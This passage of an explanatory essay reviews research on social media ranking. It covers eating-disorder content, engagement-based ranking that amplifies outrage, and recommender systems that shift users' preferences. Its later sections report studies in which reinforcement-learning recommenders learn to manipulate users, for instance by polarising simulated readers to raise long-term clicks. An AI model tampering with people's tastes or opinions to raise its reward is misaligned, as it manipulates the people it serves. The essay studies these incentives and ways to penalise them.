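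The studies so far fall short of this. Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female students for nine weeks and found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. Both the disordered eating and the engagement rose over time, so each could have reinforced the other, but Griffiths and colleagues object that the analysis mixed changes within a person with differences between people. Maes and Vandenbosch separated the two in a study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months. They found no significant effect between TikTok use and body image in either direction, but their sample was far too small to rule one out.

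Experiments provide better evidence that the videos can do harm, at least briefly. In several, young women reported lower body satisfaction after watching pro-anorexia, dieting or appearance videos. But in one of these experiments, participants who watched unrelated videos also felt worse about their bodies. Charles Sturt University's *Impact of pro-anorexia TikTok content revealed through new study* quotes a researcher's explanation that answering the same questionnaire twice in a short time may have drawn attention to appearance. An experiment that lasts a few minutes also can't show whether watching such videos for months makes someone ill.

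### Is it the hours or the videos?

Much of the argument about teenagers and social media focuses on how much time they spend on it. If compulsive use harms them, the remedy is to spend less time online, whatever the feed contains, but if the content does the harm, a different feed could help teenagers without reducing their time online.

NEDA's *Social Media Community Report* (2026), a survey by the American National Eating Disorders Association, found that people who spent more time on social media were more likely to post about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The share who posted about self-harm rose from 2 per cent among those on social media for less than an hour a day to 44 per cent among those on it for more than six. For suicidal thoughts, the share rose from 6 to 45 per cent. The sharpest increase came between users who spent three to four hours a day and those who spent five to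 six.

People in despair may well spend more time online, so the survey can't show that heavy use came before the despair. Even among people who used social media for less than an hour a day, 61 per cent said it had triggered anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

Two studies of TikTok users suggest that the kind of content people watch matters. Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, surveyed 230 students and found no link between screen time and eating disorder symptoms. Students who engaged more with videos about appearance and eating received more recommendations for them, compared their own appearance with others' more often and had more symptoms. But the students were surveyed only once, and the same pattern would appear if symptoms led people to engage with the videos.

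The 2024 comparison by Griffiths and colleagues used records from TikTok itself. People with eating disorders used the app for about as long as healthy people did, but said they found it much harder to stop. Hours of use alone would not show this difference, so a parent checking a screen-time report would miss it.

Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports on interviews with 31 British adults with eating disorders. Some participants felt "bombarded" by dieting and fitness advertisements, but feeds had also helped people. A ban or a strict time limit would cut off both harmful and helpful content.

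None of this settles the wider dispute about adolescent mental health. In their May 2026 review, Griffiths and colleagues call research on changes over time mixed and say it is unclear whether long-term TikTok use makes eating disorders worse. The studies that found no link with hours of use don't show that compulsive use is harmless, because hours are a poor measure of compulsion. Someone who watches for an hour and can't stop when she wants to may need more help than someone who happily watches for three.

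## How ranking by engagement uses anger, status and group loyalty

Most people don't have an eating disorder or a gambling problem, but almost everyone reacts when someone insults their group and cares what others think of them. A social network that ranks posts by likes, comments and shares learns from these reactions too.

### Whom people copy

People learn much of what they know from others, and since they can't pay attention to everyone, they favour certain kinds of information. *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* (Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2023) calls these PRIME, for prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional.

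These preferences usually serve people well. A young farmer learns more by copying the neighbour with the best harvests than by copying one at random, and shared customs help a group get along. Brady explained in Scientific American that noticing people who break moral rules matters because punishing them helps a community keep cooperating.

In algorithm-mediated social learning, software selects the people and posts that others learn from. Social learning helps people cooperate and solve problems, but the software selects for engagement. Brady and his co-authors call this mismatch functional misalignment. Prestige, for example, becomes a poor guide to success when people can fake it online.

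A feed that ranks posts by engagement can distort a reader's picture of other people. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, one man rages about the mayor online, and each of his posts gets twenty times as many comments as anyone else's. If everyone posts equally often and the feed shows posts in proportion to their comments, his make up 20 of every 119 posts that people see, or about one in six. A reader who takes the feed for a fair sample will think the village is much angrier than it is. Brady told Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, that amplification can make extreme views seem more legitimate and more widely held.

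### How likes teach outrage

Approval also affects what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those who received more likes and retweets when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it later.

A person can learn from likes in much the same way that a shop's app learned to open with a bargain. A man who expects five likes for any post might get 45 for an angry one. If he revises his expectation halfway towards the result, he now expects 25 likes for an angry post but still five for a calm one. After a second angry post gets 45 likes, he expects 35 for the next.

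Real tweets alone can't establish the cause, because news that makes everyone furious could increase both expressions of outrage and the likes they get. The researchers therefore also ran two experiments with 240 people in simulated Twitter environments, where approval again led to more outrage.

People also adapted to the tone around them. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to likes and retweets. People with moderate networks responded most, so likes seem to have encouraged outrage mainly among people who didn't already see a lot of it.

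Molly Crockett, the senior author, called the amplification of outrage a clear consequence of social media's business model. The study doesn't quite show that, because it measured how people respond to likes, not how Twitter ranked their posts. But ranking could easily strengthen the effect. If a furious post gets quick reactions, the system shows it to more people, who add more likes. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a loop like this, in which people seek status and so repeat whatever behaviour the algorithm rewards.

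Outrage can serve a person's interests. Crockett also pointed out that it plays a crucial role in social and political change, and someone campaigning against an injustice may be glad of every like. It is more worrying that readers overestimate it. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing their tweets, and observers who read the tweets consistently inferred more outrage than the users reported. A reader of a ranked feed may therefore see too many angry posts and also think each writer was angrier than they were.

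### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He said that research had linked passive viewing to poorer well-being, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) cites internal documents that show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

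The new objective was "meaningful social interactions". The company's internal point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text, so a significant comment initially counted as much as 30 likes. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

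| | Photo of a new dog | Article insulting the next town |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, at 1 point | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions, at 5 points | 10 | 20 |
| Significant comments, at 30 points | 3 | 40 |
| Total points | 240 | 1,320 |

The article gets fewer responses than the dog, 80 compared with 113, but scores more than five times as many points. These weights are the same for friendly and furious comments.

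Before setting the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster. People said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how, and the multipliers reflect that answer. Staff found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. The change achieved much of what the company wanted. The decline in comments slowed, though time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted.

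Publishers soon noticed that the system also rewarded posts that started arguments. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in autumn 2018 about a post listing things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

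Political parties reported the same pressure. In April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that "you use what works". Another 2019 report, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

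Facebook set the ranking weights, and the political parties learned to be nastier by watching which of their posts spread, without anyone at Facebook telling them to. This evidence has weaknesses, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and wanted the change undone, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own decision to attack. But Facebook's own data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

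### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook began giving emoji reactions five points in 2017. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression. The reasoning is sound, but a strong impression can be a bad one, and an angry face counted as much as a heart. One employee warned that the change could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

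Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's emphasis on anger. It noted that people had used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra points must have gone mostly to posts that people loved. That is a fair point about Facebook as a whole, but the report described by Nieman Lab found that angry reactions dominated many pages, where the weight would have favoured anger. The cut also did nothing about angry comments, each of which could earn six times as many points as an angry reaction had.

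Facebook's ranking system gave extra weight to posts that it predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, the company reduced this boost for civic and health information, after tests showed that doing so limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, so he was protecting the objective that had caused the problem. The company's leaders had not chosen anger as a tactic in 2018, but by this point they had heard what the ranking did and were deciding how much of it to keep.

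Andy Stone, Facebook's spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. In 2021, Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for such sensitive topics.

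### What Twitter's ranking added

Facebook's documents don't show what its users would have seen without the ranking, but the comparison was possible on Twitter, where users could switch to a chronological feed of only the accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen in each feed. The participants then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

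In the study, tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). That was about twice the difference for sadness or anxiety. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

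Readers of the ranked feed reported slightly more happiness (0.12), but also more anger (0.27), sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, since a company that wants its users to return should favour pleasant posts.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so this is another case where engagement differed from people's own judgement of what they wanted to see. It also comes close to exploitation as defined at the start, because the system appears to have gained engagement partly by showing people political posts they would rather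 not have seen. The harm from one unwanted tweet is small, though, and the study didn't measure how such harms add up.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed for each person, made up of the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed. Agan and colleagues had found that Facebook users' racial favouritism was weaker in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. But political favouritism seems to persist when people reflect on what they want, so a feed that followed their considered preferences could still favour their side.

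The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The two feeds also weren't fully independent, because the ranking had already influenced whom people followed, and therefore what their chronological feeds contained.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Participants in the Twitter audit reported how they felt straight after reading a tweet, so the audit didn't show whether those feelings last. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 election campaign. Affective polarisation means hostility towards the opposing party, as distinct from disagreement about policy.

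The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes a study in which a browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and a language model checked the political posts for eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts that participants normally saw met this standard.

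The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these differences with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which makes them sound larger than they are. Both estimates are also imprecise. For the warmer group, the data are compatible with a difference of anything from 0.15 to about 4 degrees.

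Participants rated their emotions on a scale from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Moving hostile posts down reduced anger by about five points and sadness by almost four, and adding hostile posts raised them by similar amounts. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, they found no significant differences. About three quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so they were unlikely to be just giving the answers the researchers hoped for.

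The experiment shows that hostile posts can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's ranking has this effect, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, so X's system may promote hostility mostly as a by-product of promoting politics. However, all these posts came from feeds that X had already ranked. Moderate posts may need to be unusually engaging to appear in those feeds, which would hide an advantage for hostile posts.

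### Switching the ranking off, and on

One way to test whether ranking by engagement makes people more hostile is to turn it off. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta during the 2020 American election by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Those users engaged less and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources found no effect either.

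*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Turning the ranking off had no measurable effect on people's politics, which matches the result from Meta's platforms. But turning it on made people who had been using the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

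People who switched to the ranked feed also started following more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had already found, so their chronological feeds still contained much of what the ranking had introduced them to. If this explanation is right, an experiment that turns a ranking off will underestimate its initial effect on people. But only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may respond differently from other users.

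Turning X's ranked feed on or off did not change affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike their political opponents. The ranked feed did move opinions in one political direction, but a theory based on anger would predict more dislike as well. The feed showed people more posts by activists, both liberal and conservative, and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. This different mix of sources could have changed people's opinions without making them angry.

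In 2024, researchers built their own ranking on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders write the algorithm for a feed. Northwestern University (2026) reports that 2,000 Democrats and Republicans took part over eight weeks around the election. According to a published summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the feed ranked by engagement contained more group-related, moral and emotional content than a chronological feed: 5 per cent more before the election and 23 per cent more after it. After the election, people on the engagement feed perceived about 4.5 points more dislike of the other party and enjoyed Bluesky less. Their own positions on political issues did not become detectably more extreme.

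People on the engagement feed became worse at judging what other users considered acceptable. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic political posts, even though a feed full of such posts might be expected to make them seem more acceptable. The researchers also found no sign that participants themselves began to engage more with toxic posts, but could not rule out a small change.

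Only 13.6 per cent of the participants engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three quarters of that engagement. A system that counts likes and replies therefore learns about toxic posts mainly from a few people, just as one trained on viewing time learns disproportionately from people who can't stop watching.

The longest of these experiments ran for six months and involved 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual ranking with five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce polarisation, for instance by favouring posts likely to appeal across party lines. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This supports the view that ranking can affect hostility,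 but suggests that even rankings designed to reduce it do so only slightly. The study found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Saying that an algorithm radicalises people is a stronger claim than saying it polarises them. Many critics suspected that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step towards extremist channels, because each more extreme video held their attention a little longer.

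Later research gave this idea little support. Milli and colleagues cite several studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found that such channels drew viewers who were already resentful. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared real users with automated accounts that followed only YouTube's recommendations, and found that the recommendations tended to lead to less partisan videos than the users chose. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and found little short-term effect on their opinions.

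These studies make it unlikely that recommendations radicalise large numbers of viewers, but they are less informative about rare cases. If recommendations drew one viewer in 10,000 into an extremist movement, an experiment with several thousand participants would probably include none of them, yet a platform with a billion users would have 100,000. A short experiment also can't test a process that supposedly takes months. A viewer who subscribes to an extreme channel may have found it through a recommendation long before the study began, just as X users kept following activists whom the ranking had shown them.

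### Why an angrier feed may leave opinions unchanged

Emotions pass quickly, so a tweet can make someone angry without affecting how she answers a survey about her political opponents six weeks later. In the experiment on X, the differences in anger appeared while people were scrolling and had gone by the final survey. Opinions of the opposing party also come from years of experience, family and news from elsewhere, and a week or two of posts adds little to that. The researchers who switched X's ranking on and off suggest, in a University of St.Gallen summary, that views on current issues are easier to change than deeper political identities.

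The change in what people see is often small, too. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. The extension removed roughly 15 of those, and feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees. A chronological feed would remove far fewer. If it removed a fifth of the hostile posts, and feelings changed in proportion, the effect would be

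2.1 × 0.20 / 0.91 ≈ 0.46 degrees.

An experiment needs about twenty times as many participants to detect an effect this small as it would to detect one of 2.1 degrees with the same reliability. The study on Meta's platforms was large, so it may not have lacked the participants to find an effect. But even if researchers could detect an effect this small, it would hardly matter for any one person.

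A feed can also change what people believe about others without changing their own opinions. Someone who sees the raging villager every morning may keep her view of the mayor but conclude that her neighbours hate each other. The Bluesky results fit this pattern, since people perceived more dislike without becoming more extreme. A survey of only her own opinions would not detect this change, even though the change might make her less willing to talk to her neighbours.

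Finally, these experiments change the feed for a few thousand people and leave everyone else's unchanged. The Polish party that moved to 80 per cent negative posts did so for all its followers. Followers whom researchers switch to a chronological feed still receive those posts, and so does the control group. Comparing the two groups therefore can't measure how ranking affects people by changing what gets posted.

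## How a system can change the people it learns from

A recommender system learns from clicks that its earlier recommendations have influenced. Those recommendations may have changed the person who clicked or what the system knows about that person.

### Two loops

Suppose a man would happily watch jazz, but a video app has recorded him as a pop fan. It shows him pop, he watches some of it, and the app records this as more evidence that he likes pop. Then the app happens to show him a trumpet solo. He watches it to the end, and the app starts showing him more jazz. His taste stayed the same while the app's data about him changed.

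Suppose a woman finds jazz dull, but the app keeps playing it to her, and after a month she begins to enjoy it. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by what the system showed them.

Their logs could look identical, with few jazz videos in January and many in March, so an engineer can't tell from a log which of the two loops produced it. The difference matters because a system that only discovers tastes can exploit weaknesses people already have, while one that changes people can also give them new weaknesses.

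Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found in their phone experiment that using apps is habit-forming, so apps seem to change people in at least one way.

### Why planning ahead rewards changing people

Suppose a viewer clicks on item A with probability 0.6 each time the app shows it. Her probability of clicking on item B starts at 0.5, but each showing makes her like it more and raises the probability by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9.

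| Number of showings | Expected clicks if the app always shows A | Expected clicks if the app always shows B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A system that looks one step ahead shows A, while one that plans over ten steps shows B and gets two more clicks by changing what she likes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write down the objective behind this. When a recommender system is trained by reinforcement learning, the reward at each step usually comes from engagement at that moment. In simplified form, the system looks for the recommendations a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that maximise the expected total

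E[ R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + … + R(a_H₋₁; θ_H₋₁) ].

Here H is the number of steps, R is the reward, and θ is the viewer's state of mind at each step, including her tastes, beliefs and emotions. Each recommendation can affect the next θ. The formula has no term for the change itself, so even a large change in her carries no penalty as long as she clicks more afterward.

B still wins if the system gives later clicks much less weight, as long as each click counts for more than about 52 per cent of the one before it.

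Carroll and colleagues give a harsher example, in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. Over any period longer than two steps, the system scores highest by converting him, although he would have objected beforehand.

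### Learners that are not supposed to look ahead

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data "auto-induced distributional shift". Their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that training a system only on immediate clicks may not be enough to prevent it.

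A system can change its users as a group without changing any individual. If a news site publishes inflammatory articles, moderate readers may leave while readers with extreme views stay. The remaining audience is more predictable, which counts as an improvement by the system's measure.

An incentive exists whenever a behaviour would improve the system's score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it were absent. For example, a system trained only on immediate clicks shouldn't learn to change people, because any extra clicks from doing so would come later. The researchers used two tiny problems to test whether such incentives stay hidden.

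In the first problem, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero. The best prediction was always zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict next time. In the second, an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next move, so an agent trained to maximize only its score on the current move should never cooperate.

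Ordinary learning methods almost always behaved as intended. The next experiments added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often began to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that had cooperated earlier had higher scores at each replacement, so they spread.

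Cooperation also appeared without selection among copies. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent set to ignore the future cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly followed cooperative ones and earned zero, while its selfish moves mostly followed selfish ones and lost half a point. Its records therefore made cooperation look better than it was at any single step.

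Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site. They assumed that showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers visit more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra shift appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, so a weak system might pass a safety test that a stronger version would fail.

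The researchers emphasise that they built the readers' changes into the simulation. They found that a new training method can increase those changes even if the objective stays the same. Ordinary business practice may have a similar effect. If a company runs two ranking systems for three months and keeps the one that ends with more clicks, it will favour a system that has made its users easier to please, even if neither system plans ahead.

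### A simulated feed that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) is about systems that plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as manipulation of people's opinions by such a system, through its recommendations, to increase long-term engagement. They distinguish between a system that could learn to do this and one that has learned it. To tell whether a system has learned it, one would compare its recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect people's preferences.

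Their simulated system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. It trained on five types of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing left-wing users a right-wing article made them more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75 per cent, and the reverse held for right-wing users. This assumption came from research by Christopher Bail and others, who found that seeing a lot of content from the other side can often make people more polarised.

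Using Q-learning, the system learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. If the user leaned left, it then mostly recommended right-wing articles, even though these got few clicks. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the opposite with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they liked, since nothing it showed them changed their tastes. It used the same strategy on types of user it had not been trained on.

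Showing the strong left user right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each right-wing article raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a tenth. Seven right-wing articles get 0.7 clicks on average and raise that chance to its maximum. The remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing articles, then get 17.25. The total is about 18 clicks, compared with 12 if the system had shown only left-wing articles.

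The result depends heavily on how easily people change. If each opposing article raised the chance by less than about 2.6 per cent, tampering with this user would gain nothing over 30 recommendations. Over 1,000 recommendations, a rise of less than a tenth of one per cent would be enough, provided it lasted. Real platforms make thousands of recommendations to each user, so even a weak effect could create an incentive to tamper. But the system would have to detect that effect among everything else that influences clicks, which would be far harder than in a simulation with three sources.

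Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards without a strategy of polarising anyone, although its random choices would have polarised some users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result could also be encouraging, since a company might give up very little by ruling such strategies out.

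### Charging a system for the changes it causes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies predict such changes before releasing a system. A company would train a model on past recommendations and the choices people made, then use it to simulate how people's tastes would change under the new system.

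The company would also need a standard for judging the predicted changes. The researchers suggest comparing them with "safe shifts", changes that seem unlikely to do much harm. One option is no change, and another is the change that would occur if people saw randomly chosen items, which the researchers call a natural preference shift.

A test of the idea used simulated users whose tastes could change over ten steps. These users tended to adopt tastes that the feed would satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a system could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes.

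The table shows the total engagement each system achieved and how much users would have valued the same items, both with their original tastes and with tastes that had shifted naturally.

| System | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
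| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by about a third, but it led users to items that had negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty added the other two columns to the objective with equal weight. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but for the planning system it was 30 per cent, which few companies would willingly accept.

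The size of the penalty matters too. In the example, judged by the viewer's original tastes, ten showings of B are worth 5.0 clicks and ten of A are worth 6.0. If the company gives those tastes a weight of w, B scores 8.0 + 5.0w and A scores 6.0 + 6.0w. A scores higher only if w is greater than 2, so a smaller penalty would not change the system's behaviour.

A real company can't observe people's tastes directly, so it would have to rely on the predictive model. In one test, the model estimated the combined score of the unpenalised planning system, which changed people most, at 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was nearly right, at 15.15 instead of 15.52. The model still ranked the two systems correctly.

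### Drifting without a plan

The system that looked only one step ahead also pulled users' tastes towards the same region, though less strongly. The example of items A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose a system shows A almost every time but occasionally tries B to keep its estimates up to date. Each trial makes the viewer a little fonder of B. After two trials, her chance of clicking on B is 0.7, and once the system's estimates reflect this change, it shows her B from then on.

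The system has ended up where planning would have led it, although it only picked the item that seemed best at the time. If her new fondness for B faded between the occasional trials, the system would stay with A, whereas a planning system could show B several times in a row until the fondness lasted. Short-sighted training therefore removes the reward for changing people, but the system can still change them.

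### What happens on real platforms

Some of the conditions for user tampering exist outside simulations. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube and Meta, among others, have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, which has significantly improved performance. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They had designed their own simulation so that a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and acknowledged that a system would not do so in every real setting.

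Evidence that a deployed system influences its users isn't enough to show that it tampers with them. In the experiment that switched on X's ranked feed, for example, people's views on some political issues shifted, but this doesn't mean that X's system selected posts because those views would make people easier to engage. Researchers would also have to show that the shift increased later engagement and that training had favoured it for that reason. The comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest would settle this, but it requires a world in which recommendations don't affect people.

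Field evidence is better for the other loop, in which a system's data change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos gently telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week, the platform gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

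The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. Late-night use in the first group was nearly 15 per cent higher during the campaign, and total use was about 2 per cent higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect.

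Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign accidentally gave the system new data about its users' tastes. The system had shown some people little celebrity content, so it had little chance to learn that they liked it until they responded to a reminder. After the boost ended, the first group's feeds still contained relatively more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books, farming and cars. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos had been seeing before the campaign.

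This pattern is good evidence that the system updated its recommendations, though the researchers inferred the update from the feeds and couldn't observe it directly. Their theory also predicts the largest change for people who had received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The people may also have changed, which is harder to rule out. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, not reshuffle 38 categories of video. That is evidence against habit as the only explanation, but staying up late for a week may also make it harder to go to bed the week after. Late-night use remained higher after the increase in total use had faded, as one would expect if some people had got used to staying up.

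The study measured engagement but not well-being. The researchers describe the new recommendations as a better match between videos and viewers, but tired viewers who can't put their phones down would produce the same numbers. Either way, a campaign meant to send people to bed unintentionally gave the system data that helped keep them up.

### Can users resist?

People who notice that a feed is changing them can stop clicking. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model how well this works. Opinions in the model lie between −1 and 1. After a click,

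new opinion = α × original opinion + β × friends' average opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation.

If the user doesn't click, the recommendation gets no weight, and the other two weights increase proportionally so that they add up to 1. A "reactive" user clicks less often when her opinion has moved too far from where it started.

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, everyone's opinion starts at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. The opinions of people who click every time settle at about 0.29. If one woman stops clicking, her opinion falls to about 0.11. It stays above 0 because her friends keep clicking and she keeps listening to them.

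Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a reactive user's chance of clicking shrinks towards zero if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original view. She limits the change in her opinion by gradually giving up the recommendations, including whatever she enjoyed about them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much she values keeping her opinion compared with enjoying the content.

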